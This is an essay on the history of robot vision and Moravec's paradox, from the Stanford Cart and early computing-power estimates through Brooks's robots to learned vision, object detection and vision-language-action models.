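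Three years later, Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, reported that the vision system could still handle only objects with flat, uniform surfaces. Yet they listed milestones and said they would be surprised if any took as long as three years. These included a robot that could find and replace a faulty part on an unfamiliar circuit board after hearing ordinary English instructions, and one that could make a cup of instant coffee. In 1966 the group had allowed a few weeks for work on cups and tools. By 1973 they understood much better why real objects were difficult, but they still expected quick progress.

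In Britain that year, the Science Research Council published a much harsher assessment by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but thought the attempt to connect them by building general robots had largely failed. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", meaning the number of possibilities a program must consider grows enormously as a problem gets larger.

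His critics answered in print and in a televised debate. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh had a robot, Freddy. After people had taught it each part of a toy car, it could use its camera to pick the parts out of a heap and then assemble them. John McCarthy of Stanford replied that intelligence was a subject in its own right, not just a link between two others, and that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. Minsky's 1960 warning about chess supports that last claim.

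Lighthill was right that general robots were far off, but his diagnosis of combinatorial explosion explains only part of the trouble with vision. With fourteen possible names for each of ten patches, SRI's labelling method had 14¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 290 billion. Rules about neighbours can eliminate most of these, as Waltz showed with lines. Shakey's false alarms about the floor had an unrelated cause. Its program looked for changes in brightness, which can occur where there is no obstacle.

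### The Stanford Cart

Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, had to work in places that nobody had painted for it. It was about the size of a card table, and its only sensor was a television camera. Engineers had built it in the early 1960s to study how people on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon. Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot* (1980), recounts the attempts to make it drive itself. Rod Schmidt got it to follow a white line, but this "worked occasionally" because the picture was full of irrelevant detail and the light kept changing. Bruce Baumgart planned to compare the camera's picture with drawings generated from a detailed model of the surroundings. His graphics worked reasonably well, but his rebuilt radio control was so bad that the Cart did the opposite of its steering commands one time in three.

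Moravec first tried to measure distances by tracking points as the Cart rolled forward. This gave the wrong answer 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Even at 10 per cent, if the errors were independent, the chance of getting through twenty steps without a mistake would be only about 12 per cent. He found a better method by watching some pet lizards, which swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He put the camera on a sliding mount so that it could also move from side to side.

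At each stop, as Moravec explains, the camera took about nine pictures while sliding along a 50-centimetre track. The program chose about thirty distinctive spots in one picture, found them in the others, and calculated their distances from how far they had shifted. This method resolves the ambiguity in the earlier example, because if that camera slides half a metre sideways, the image of the pistol 2 metres away shifts by 12.5 millimetres and that of the large model 20 metres away by 1.25 millimetres. The program then planned a path well clear of every spot, moved the Cart about a metre and started again.

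Each of these steps took 10 to 15 minutes, so the Cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. Its camera batteries lasted at most five hours, and the shared computer was free enough only on some nights between two and six in the morning and on some weekend mornings. The complete system was ready two weeks before the laboratory moved. Moravec spent the first week fixing bugs, and in the second he completed three runs of about 20 metres and abandoned two others early.

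Both long indoor runs were nearly perfect. In one, the Cart steered around a chair and two cardboard obstacles before a cluttered wall stopped it. In the other, it reached a narrow gap on a harder course, where Moravec had to end the run because the battery was running down and other people needed the computer.

The outdoor run went worse. The program repeatedly underestimated how far the Cart had moved, so it recorded the same obstacles in two places and treated a clear path as blocked. After Moravec restarted it to clear its map, the Cart drove into a large cardboard shape that the program had failed to detect. He moved the shape out of the way and let the Cart continue. Baumgart's plan, preserved by SAILDART (1972), an archive of the laboratory's computer files, had assumed that nothing would move except the Cart and the sun. But the computer was so slow that the sun's movement caused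 some of the errors, because shadows shifted by up to half a metre between steps and the program tended to track their sharp edges.

The program never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed plain white cardboard objects about half the time. A chair usually gave it five to ten spots to track, while blank cardboard gave it two to four at best. Moravec found this ironic, because plain blocks were the only things Shakey could handle. Shakey's vision depended on smooth surfaces with clear edges, while the Cart's depended on surfaces full of detail.

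Some of these failures had simple remedies. The program had located a few points on every obstacle that the Cart hit, but had discarded them because it could not match them after the next move. Moravec concluded that keeping these points for planning would have prevented all the worst misses, though the Cart would have swerved a few times around obstacles that did not exist. When he later made the program account for how far it had commanded the Cart to move, and reran it on the outdoor pictures, almost all the position errors disappeared. He never tried either change on the moving Cart.

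In *1981-3*, a reprinted account of his next robot, Moravec wrote that the problem "was harder than I had guessed". A faster computer would have helped with the moving shadows but not with the blank cardboard, which had no detail. The Cart could not recognise anything. It treated a chair and a parked car alike, as collections of points to avoid, which is enough for steering around things but useless for a rule about weapons. Moravec thought that a robot servant or an automatic car would have to recognise many of the things it met to be safe, and that this would take methods and processing power that did not yet exist.

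## Moravec's paradox: the argument, the numbers and the critics

Moravec had been programming computers to see since the early 1970s, and in his book *Mind Children* (1988) he concluded that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

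Others made related remarks, though not all about the same thing. Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", which is a point about introspection. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, later recalled that early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus. They had left out what small children do without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. The psychologist Steven Pinker went furthest, summing up thirty-five years of research in *The Language Instinct* (1994) as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

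People now use the name for at least three claims:

- The historical report is that machines up to the 1980s did better on tests of adult reasoning than at a small child's seeing and moving.
- The computing-cost claim is that seeing and moving take far more computation than reasoning does.
- The forecasting rule is that machines will master what people find hard before they master what people find easy.

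The historical report is mostly right, and it doesn't depend on the other two claims. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described what happened when laboratories attached cameras and arms to computers that could already prove theorems. "What a shock!" he wrote. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 his university, Carnegie Mellon, had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

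Moravec's paradox would have been less of a surprise to Alan Turing, who expected machines to have trouble with sensing and moving. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) recounts that around 1948 Turing considered which abilities to mechanise first. He thought that learning languages would depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible", and recommended games and codebreaking because they needed little contact with the outside world. One reason early machines did so well at games is that Turing, a founder of the field, had picked games partly to avoid seeing and moving.

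The comparison between reasoning and perception was also uneven, because a chess program receives its position as clean symbols and has a complete set of rules. Reasoning programs without those advantages did badly too. Moravec pointed out that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

### From one retina to a whole brain

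To turn the historical report into a claim about computing cost, Moravec needed to know how much computation seeing takes. He started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it was fairly well understood and engineers had written programs that did some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, sets out the calculation:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports on a small patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there, so one picture requires a million detections.
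2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million for the picture.
3. The retina processes about ten pictures a second. A computer would therefore have to carry out 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

In symbols, the retina needs 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, and the brain needs 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴.

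Robot builders had far less computing power than this. Moravec (1998) estimates in *Power and Presence* that from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS to work with, a thousandth of his figure for one retina. If he was right, that would explain why the Stanford Cart spent ten minutes or more computing for each metre it moved.

The first three steps are reasonable if the retina only detects edges and movement, but *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) points out that it can also anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting, and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output better than many simpler models put its computation at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith is very unsure of those numbers, though, and the networks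 may use far more computation than the task requires.

Scaling up to the whole brain is even less reliable, and Moravec himself called it "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). The right scaling factor isn't obvious. The dimensions he gives for the retina imply that the brain has at least 30,000 times its volume, so 100,000 is a round figure. By neuron count, the ratio is closer to 1,000, since he estimates that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion.

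When a journal published the argument, Hanson (1998) complained in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. Other commentators raised some, including Anders Sandberg, who noted that the retina is unusually regular, highly optimised and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same space. Moravec replied that the retina might compute either more or less than the rest of the brain in a given space. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina because vision matters so much and the tissue must be thin, or looser constraints elsewhere in the brain may have allowed better designs.

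The estimates for a whole brain have varied accordingly. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traces how his own figure grew.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of neurons in the cortex | 10¹⁶ |
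| Carlsmith, 2020 | Moravec's retina figure, scaled in several ways | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Neural-network models of the retina, scaled in several ways | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

Carlsmith, who also used other methods, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software. Moravec's figure is within a factor of ten of that, which is good for such a rough method. All the estimates in the table are at least a million times the 10⁶ operations per second of a 1-MIPS robot, so such a robot had far too little computing power whichever estimate is closest.

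Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, an IBM machine, used special chips that did the work of an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed only 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

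Chess casts some doubt on the claim that reasoning takes little computing power. Moravec's figures make one neuron worth about a thousandth of a MIPS, and in *Ripples and Puddles* he gives the visual cortex ten billion neurons. That comes to about 10 million MIPS for most of human vision, against 3 million for champion chess, so by his own conversion the two need roughly the same computing power. With 1 MIPS, early computers reasoned at the level of beginners and students. Machines became world champions at chess only after its prestige had attracted money and special hardware that robots never got.

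### Was speed what the robots lacked?

Many AI researchers thought 1 MIPS was plenty. Moravec remembers his supervisor John McCarthy arguing that existing computers would be enough for human-level intelligence after some theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly said would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec traces this confidence to arithmetic. The first electronic computers seemed immensely powerful because they did the work of thousands of clerks, but people are terrible at arithmetic, so the comparison was misleading. A person uses tens of billions of neurons, in a brain that evolved for other things, to process about one digit a second. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and made a mistake at the 528th. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion. If someone could rewire a brain as ten billion arithmetic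 circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would outdo an early computer a millionfold. Robotics was the first field to compare computers with people at something people do well.

McCarthy's side had a good reply in an earlier paper, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), which made a similar calculation for the whole visual system. Moravec estimated that the system performs about a thousand simple operations on each picture and handles ten pictures a second. Stanford's computer would need 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of a million points, which made it about 1.6 million times too slow.

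McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, redid the calculation as running time. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and a newer computer would need about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if only speed were missing, Moravec should have been able to show human-level vision on a single picture by running the machine over a weekend, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the power. He thought that well-programmed computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence, but even he was less confident about vision, adding "and perhaps human-level vision".

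This is a strong objection to the view that robots needed only faster hardware. A slow computer with enough memory can do anything a fast one can, given enough time, and no one had a program that would have worked even then. The objection is weaker against the view that researchers needed faster hardware to find such a program, because at nearly two days a picture, a researcher gets fewer than 200 attempts a year. Moravec had already suggested something like this in 1976, when he wrote that more computing power would let people compare competing methods by experiment. He likened it to flight, where a strong enough engine will get even a badly designed aeroplane off the ground, and designers can improve it once it flies.

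The 1990s provided a partial test. According to Moravec, computers had become far cheaper over the previous decades, but AI budgets had fallen just as fast, so laboratories that moved from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s still had about 1 MIPS. Computing power then rose to 10 MIPS by 1993 and over 100 by 1997. During those years, programs began to read print and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across the country mostly unaided.

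By Moravec's account, a robot could follow a white line with 1 MIPS of computing power, follow a road with 100 MIPS, and find solid objects in clutter with 10,000 MIPS. A robot looking for a dropped pistol in a boardroom would be at the top of that range, where his data ended.

Hanson doubted that this pattern was general. Many researchers had avoided the fields on Moravec's list because they seemed limited by computer speed, so it was unsurprising that those fields advanced as computers got faster. Progress in other fields might depend on how much a program knew. Moravec agreed that intuition would take terabytes of knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. He also sketched a model in which firing all but ten of a thousand researchers, and buying supercomputers for those ten, would provide enough power for human-level AI in year 14 instead of year 20. He didn't recommend doing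 this, because ten people could not do enough trial and error.

Moravec's own examples also have a confounding factor, because computers became faster in the same period that programs began to learn recognition from data. In the late 1980s, good programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Carnegie Mellon's 1992 speech recogniser, Sphinx II, had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. The record of the 1990s therefore cannot show how far hand-written vision programs would have got on speed alone.

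### Testing the evolutionary argument

Moravec also explained why seeing should cost so much. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection keeps improving a skill, so the oldest skills are the most refined.
2. The more refined a skill is, the harder it is to build a machine that matches it.
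3. The oldest skills work without conscious effort, so they feel easy.
4. Therefore skills that feel easy will tend to be hard for machines, while skills that take effort need not be.

A skill's age alone is not enough to support the first premise. Even bacteria can move towards light, and around 1950 William Grey Walter built robot "tortoises" that did so with a light sensor and two valve amplifiers. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, adds that selection refines a skill only if being better at it helps an animal to survive and reproduce. Basic communication is very old, for instance, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. Computers easily exchange information faster than people do. Erdil also notes that extra time makes no difference if evolution found the best design early.

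The second premise depends on what evolution built. Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain, but this cannot be literally true of the brain's individual connections. Erdil explains that a brain has around 100 trillion synapses, while the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs. The genome can specify the general layout, some instincts and a way of learning, and the rest has to come from experience after birth. Moravec himself made much the same observation about the genome.

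If much of the skill comes from learning, engineers need a workable learning method and plenty of examples, rather than a copy of every detail that evolved over a billion years. They can give a machine more examples than any child gets. They also don't have to follow the route evolution took. McCarthy remarked in 1976 that evolution could not have reached every possible design. At the time, Moravec drew a more optimistic lesson from it. He suspected that intelligence was not so difficult to construct, because octopuses and birds had developed it largely independently of mammals.

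The third premise holds up best. Research in the previous decades had shown that people notice little of how they see, and Erdil adds another reason why seeing feels easy. People judge a task's difficulty partly by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. A chess champion is vastly better than the average player, but hardly anyone is ten times better than their neighbours at recognising a cup. A skill looks ordinary if natural selection has brought nearly everyone close to the same high standard.

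The evolutionary argument is a decent reason to expect that matching human eyesight will be hard, but it gives no estimate of how hard, or of how long the difficulty will last once machines can learn.

### Brooks and robots without a central model

Moravec's main remedy for the shortage was more computing power. Brooks tried to build robots that needed less of it.

Brooks observed that Shakey, the Cart and similar robots all repeated the same cycle of sensing the world, building a model of it, planning a route through the model, and acting. They were very slow even on the largest computers their laboratories had, and they spent most of the time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning. They also worked only where almost nothing moved. Researchers had expected to solve static environments first and then move on to changing ones, but none of these early systems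 got that far.

Brooks thought a robot could not obtain a complete model of its surroundings and, for much everyday activity, did not need one. From the mid-1980s he built robots from layers of simple behaviours, which he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest might turn the robot away from anything close by, the next might make it wander, and another might send it towards a distant open space. All the layers run at once, and a higher one can override a lower one, but the robot still avoids walls if the layer that seeks open space fails.

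A robot like this can steer around a chair without representing it as a chair, or even as an object with a position on a map. Some of these robots could run on simple logic circuits with a little timing hardware. *Physical Artificial Life* (Brooks, 1993) describes machines weighing from 50 grams to 50 kilograms, and a long-term goal of robots that could survive for months without human help.

These robots complicate the claim about how much computing perception needs, because they show that the amount depends on what a machine has to find out. Avoiding a wall takes very little computing. The Cart's program needed a lot because it calculated the positions of dozens of points before each move, and recognising everything in a room would take far more.

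The method suits a rule such as "stop if something is close" much better than one about weapons. To keep track of a pistol that a man has slipped into his jacket, the robot needs some record of a thing it can't see. Critics often accused Brooks of rejecting all internal representation, but in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* he answered that a robot could have "partial models of the world". Such a model could record that the man has a gun in his jacket, though the robot would still need good enough vision to detect the gun.

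Other critics doubted that robots wandering and following corridors would ever lead to higher abilities. *Intelligence without Robots*, a direct reply to Brooks, argued that AI research didn't need robots, because a program could face a real, changing environment inside an operating system or a database, where experiments were cheaper.

### Which tasks count

Newell (1983) rejected the contrast between easy reasoning and hard perception five years before *Mind Children*. His *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* describes how AI research split into two groups between about 1955 and 1965. One group worked with continuous quantities and networks, and tried to build machines that learned to recognise letters, speech and pictures. The other wrote programs that manipulated symbols, mainly for games, proofs and puzzles.

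The symbol group, which became known as AI, considered recognition intellectually shallow. Newell writes that, in reaction, "a myth grew up" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate, while the abilities people share with animals were very difficult. On this view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on.

Newell, a leader of the symbol group, gives little argument that the myth was false, and he warns readers that he is a partisan. His account is more useful for its dates. If people were already arguing in the early 1960s that recognition was the hard part, Moravec was restating an old position with better evidence, and the usual story that everyone thought perception was easy is wrong.

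The split may also have slowed progress in computer vision. In 1971 the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. As a result, much of the research on machines that learned to recognise things took place outside the field that was trying to build robots.

A more thorough attack came from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the two are opposed. Most people who cite the paradox have in mind only the tasks that AI researchers find interesting. Narayanan's examples fill all four boxes of a table:

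| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; picking hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers routinely solve thousands of problems like those in the top left. Serious researchers tend to avoid problems like those in the bottom right because they see no way to make progress. That leaves the boxes containing soccer and web search, and anyone who looks only at those two will conclude that tasks easy for humans are hard for machines, and vice versa.

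This objection succeeds against Pinker's slogan and the forecasting rule, because both depend on a relationship that holds across tasks in general, and nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from. It is much weaker against the historical report, since Moravec compared particular abilities and the robots did take hours to pick up blocks. It doesn't apply to the retina calculation, which estimates the computing power needed for one job and so requires no sample.

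Narayanan's other main example is vision, which was the standard illustration of the paradox until people stopped citing it after 2012, when learned recognition improved dramatically. Narayanan says that researchers had worked out most of the underlying scientific ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but that progress had to wait for graphics processors, the chips that made large neural networks practical. This history counts against using the paradox to predict that vision would stay hard, but it tends to support Moravec's claim about the computing required, since he had always maintained that machines would see better once they had more power.

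### The paradox as a forecast

The hardware Moravec forecast in 1988 arrived on time or early. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith reports that in 2020 a graphics processor at about that price could do up to 100 trillion, although arithmetic operations and instructions are only roughly comparable.

In 1991 Moravec predicted that robots would first become useful, then learn, then rehearse tasks in simulation, and only in the 2030s combine these skills with human-like reasoning. He expected separate reasoning programs to be superhuman by then. In 2000 he thought that general-purpose robots able to do almost any simple chore might exist by 2010. No such robot existed by that date, although there was enough computing power for a capable one.

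Erdil refines the paradox. He expects machines to take over a task earlier if evolution has done little to optimise human performance at it and training data are plentiful. A wide gap between average and excellent performers is a rough sign that evolution has done little. He therefore expected machines to take over software engineering, writing novels, making music and the abstract parts of mathematics and science early. He expected the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to follow later because it demands fine perception and movement. He admits that these predictions are speculative.

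Narayanan distrusts both halves of the paradox. He warns that a breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow, so the paradox offers false comfort to people with physical jobs. He also thinks it has encouraged exaggerated hopes for machine reasoning. Programs such as Shakey's planner worked in narrow worlds with fixed rules, and machines may not be able to acquire abstract reasoning without everyday knowledge. In January 2026, he still considered it very much an unsolved problem to build machines that reason well enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research.

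Ten months later, AI helped to settle one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line",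 as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof supports the part about mathematics in the forecast Erdil had published almost two years earlier. It also means Narayanan's remark about scientific research needs narrowing. A proof has to obey fixed rules, as a chess game does, but nobody could list in advance the ideas this one would need. Mathematicians had searched for them for more than 160 years. The result also lends some support to *Intelligence without Robots*, since Claude has no body.

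However, the proof is poor evidence that reasoning needs little computing power. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning ran at about 1 MIPS. Models like Claude are large neural networks trained on many chips, and Erdil estimates that a single leading chip of 2024 had about the raw processing power of a human brain. Machines reached this level of reasoning only when they had the sort of computing power that Moravec had thought necessary for seeing. The paradox also compares reasoning with perception and movement, and a result in mathematics can't establish how far machines still lag in those.

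Narayanan had also suggested why some reasoning might stay hard, and the proof fits his suggestion well. Machines improve quickly where they can get immediate and accurate feedback. A chess program learns whether it won, and Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof, but no program can instantly grade a million legal arguments or check whether a man who has raised his hands has really given up. Whether a photograph contains a pistol is an easier case, because people can label many photographs and a program can compare its guesses with their labels.

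## 2012 to 2026: learned vision and learned movement

Machines learned to recognise cups by guessing what was in millions of photographs and comparing each guess with the photograph's label. The labels came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues assembled by downloading photographs from the web and paying online workers to label them. An annual contest gave each program about 1.2 million of these photographs to learn from, in 1,000 categories, and then tested it on new ones. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and the contest counted an error only if all five were wrong.

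In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their original paper) describes the network, which had 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million adjustable numbers. The researchers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards designed for video games.

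The runner-up's program also learned from the photographs, but people had designed the measurements it took from each picture, such as the directions in which brightness changed. Both teams had modern computers and the same labelled examples, so the contest came close to directly testing whether hand-designed measurements would be enough on fast hardware, though the network also did more arithmetic. Within a few years, most of the field had switched to networks.

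### How the network learned

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations using adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In a convolutional network, the kind that won in 2012, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the brightness underneath and adds up the results. A row of weights −1, 0, 1 gives 0 on a plain patch with brightness 10, 10, 10, but 80 on a patch with brightness 10, 50, 90, so it marks places where the picture gets brighter from left to right. Roberts's 1963 program looked for much the same thing, but Roberts had to choose the rule himself. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and eventually to something like a handle.

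The last layer gives each category a score *s*, and the network converts the scores into probabilities:

p(category) = e^s ÷ (the sum of e^s over all categories).

Suppose there are three categories, and the network scores a photograph 2 for cup, 1 for pistol and 0 for drill. The probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the label says "pistol", the network's error is

L = −ln p(pistol) = −ln 0.245 ≈ 1.41.

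If the network had given the pistol 90 per cent, L would have been only about 0.11. A method called backpropagation works out how much L would change if each weight were slightly larger. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces L:

new weight = old weight − η × (change in L per unit of weight),

where η is a small step size. The Toronto group went through the whole collection about 90 times.

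Training a network on examples avoids two problems that had defeated hand-written rules. Nobody has to describe a cup, as Papert tried to describe a cylinder, because the network learns from the examples how cups vary. The stages also no longer have to work separately. Minsky and Papert had complained that a line-finder couldn't pick out the marks that mattered without information about what the object was. When a network is trained, an error in the final label changes the weights of the first layer too, so the early layers come to measure whatever helps the later ones.

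The new programs had no explicit steps for finding lines, shape or shading, or for correcting colours for the lighting, although such steps had dominated earlier research. But Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, points out that people still designed part of the solution. The 2012 network learned what to look for, but its designers chose the sliding grids, which guarantee that it recognises a cat in the corner of a picture in the same way as one in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima had used this design in the 1970s, inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

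### From naming a picture to describing a scene

The 2012 network could label the main subject of a picture. For an image of ED-209's boardroom, the label might have been "desk", which would have been correct but no help in applying a rule about weapons. A robot with such a rule also needs the locations of objects, which an object detector can provide.

Early detectors of this kind cut about 2,000 promising regions out of a picture and ran a classifier on each, which was slow. From about 2015, faster designs processed the whole picture once and predicted many boxes together, each with a label and a confidence score. To train and test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn, using the ratio

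overlap = area shared by both boxes ÷ total area the two boxes cover.

If the predicted box and the correct box are both 10 pixels square and the predicted one is 5 pixels too far to the right, they share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the overlap is a third. Many tests require an overlap of at least a half. When several predicted boxes cover the same object, the program keeps the one with the highest score. A robot can now tell whether there is a pistol in view and where it is, but not who is holding it.

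A tracker connects the boxes from one frame of video to the next. It predicts where each object should be from its recent movement, then matches the predictions with the new boxes by position and often by appearance. A robot can use these matches to judge whether the gun on the floor is the one that was in the man's hand a second ago. If no box matches, a simple tracker keeps the old prediction for perhaps a second and then deletes the object. It would therefore treat a gun that has been put in a jacket pocket the same as a gun in plain view that the detector has missed.

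Classifiers and most early detectors had a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model does not, because it learns from enormous numbers of pictures together with text. It cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, the same form it uses for pieces of words. A single network then processes the squares together with the words of a question and produces an answer one piece of a word at a time. A robot can use the model to answer a question such as "Is the man holding the gun, or is it on the table?", even if nobody trained it for that question. However, the model can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

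### What learned vision still gets wrong

Small objects are hard to recognise because they take up few pixels. A camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip 40 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres. That is 48 pixels per metre, so a 20-centimetre pistol is about 10 pixels long. If the program shrinks the picture to a third of its width to save time, the pistol is only about 3 pixels long, and training cannot recover the lost detail.

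A network can also match people on a test while relying on different clues, and then fail where those clues are missing. By the time of Kellman Lab's interview *Challenges for AI visual recognition*, networks could sort standard test images into a thousand categories about as well as people. Philip Kellman, a psychologist at UCLA, tested how they handled shape alone. They recognised photographs of real horses, which have the texture of a horse and usually a field behind them, but might call a glass ornament of a horse a hook or a corkscrew. Kellman also suspected they might fail to recognise a stop sign with graffiti on it. He tested networks of the 2012 type, so his results don't set a limit on today's models, which have learned from far more varied pictures.

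Kellman also thought nobody had solved how a machine could recognise a plate that other plates partly cover. People fill in the hidden part without noticing. Robots have since become fairly good at picking up dishes in real kitchens, so partial covering is less of a barrier than it was.

Judging how far an action has progressed is still difficult. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that interprets video and plans for a robot. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, it was 57.4 per cent accurate at identifying which fifth of a task a robot had reached, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing. It was much better at identifying the moment when an action should stop or was complete, with 91.3 per cent accuracy. Its average timing error was 0.96 seconds, which hardly matters when a robot is wiping a table but is long enough for a man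 to pick up a gun or put one down.

### Robots that learn to move

While vision was improving quickly, robots still moved badly. In 2015 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest to develop robots for disaster areas. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall, while people guided it over an unreliable radio link. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took over 44 minutes. Several robots fell over at the door or while getting out of the vehicle.

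Ten years later, speakers at a conference told Fortune (2025) that humanoid robots could run, dance and do backflips, but many still had trouble with stairs or a glass of water. A likely reason is that a backflip on a flat floor depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can simulate well, so a program can practise the movement millions of times on a computer. To pick up a glass, the robot has to find it, judge where to hold it, and adjust its grip to an object it may never have handled.

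The main recent method extends vision-language models to movement. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and produces commands for the robot's joints. It learns mainly from demonstrations in which people steer a robot by remote control. The American company Physical Intelligence built one called π0.5, which first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces one second of movement as 50 small commands.

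Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) tested a model in rooms that were not in its training data. It also tested versions trained without some of that data, measuring how often each version chose the right object and how often it put the object in the right place.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: chosen / put away | Unfamiliar kinds: chosen / put away |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% / 83% | 94% / 94% |
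| No images and text from the web | 86% / 82% | 80% / 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% / 67% | 67% / 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 66% / 57% | 33% / 31% |

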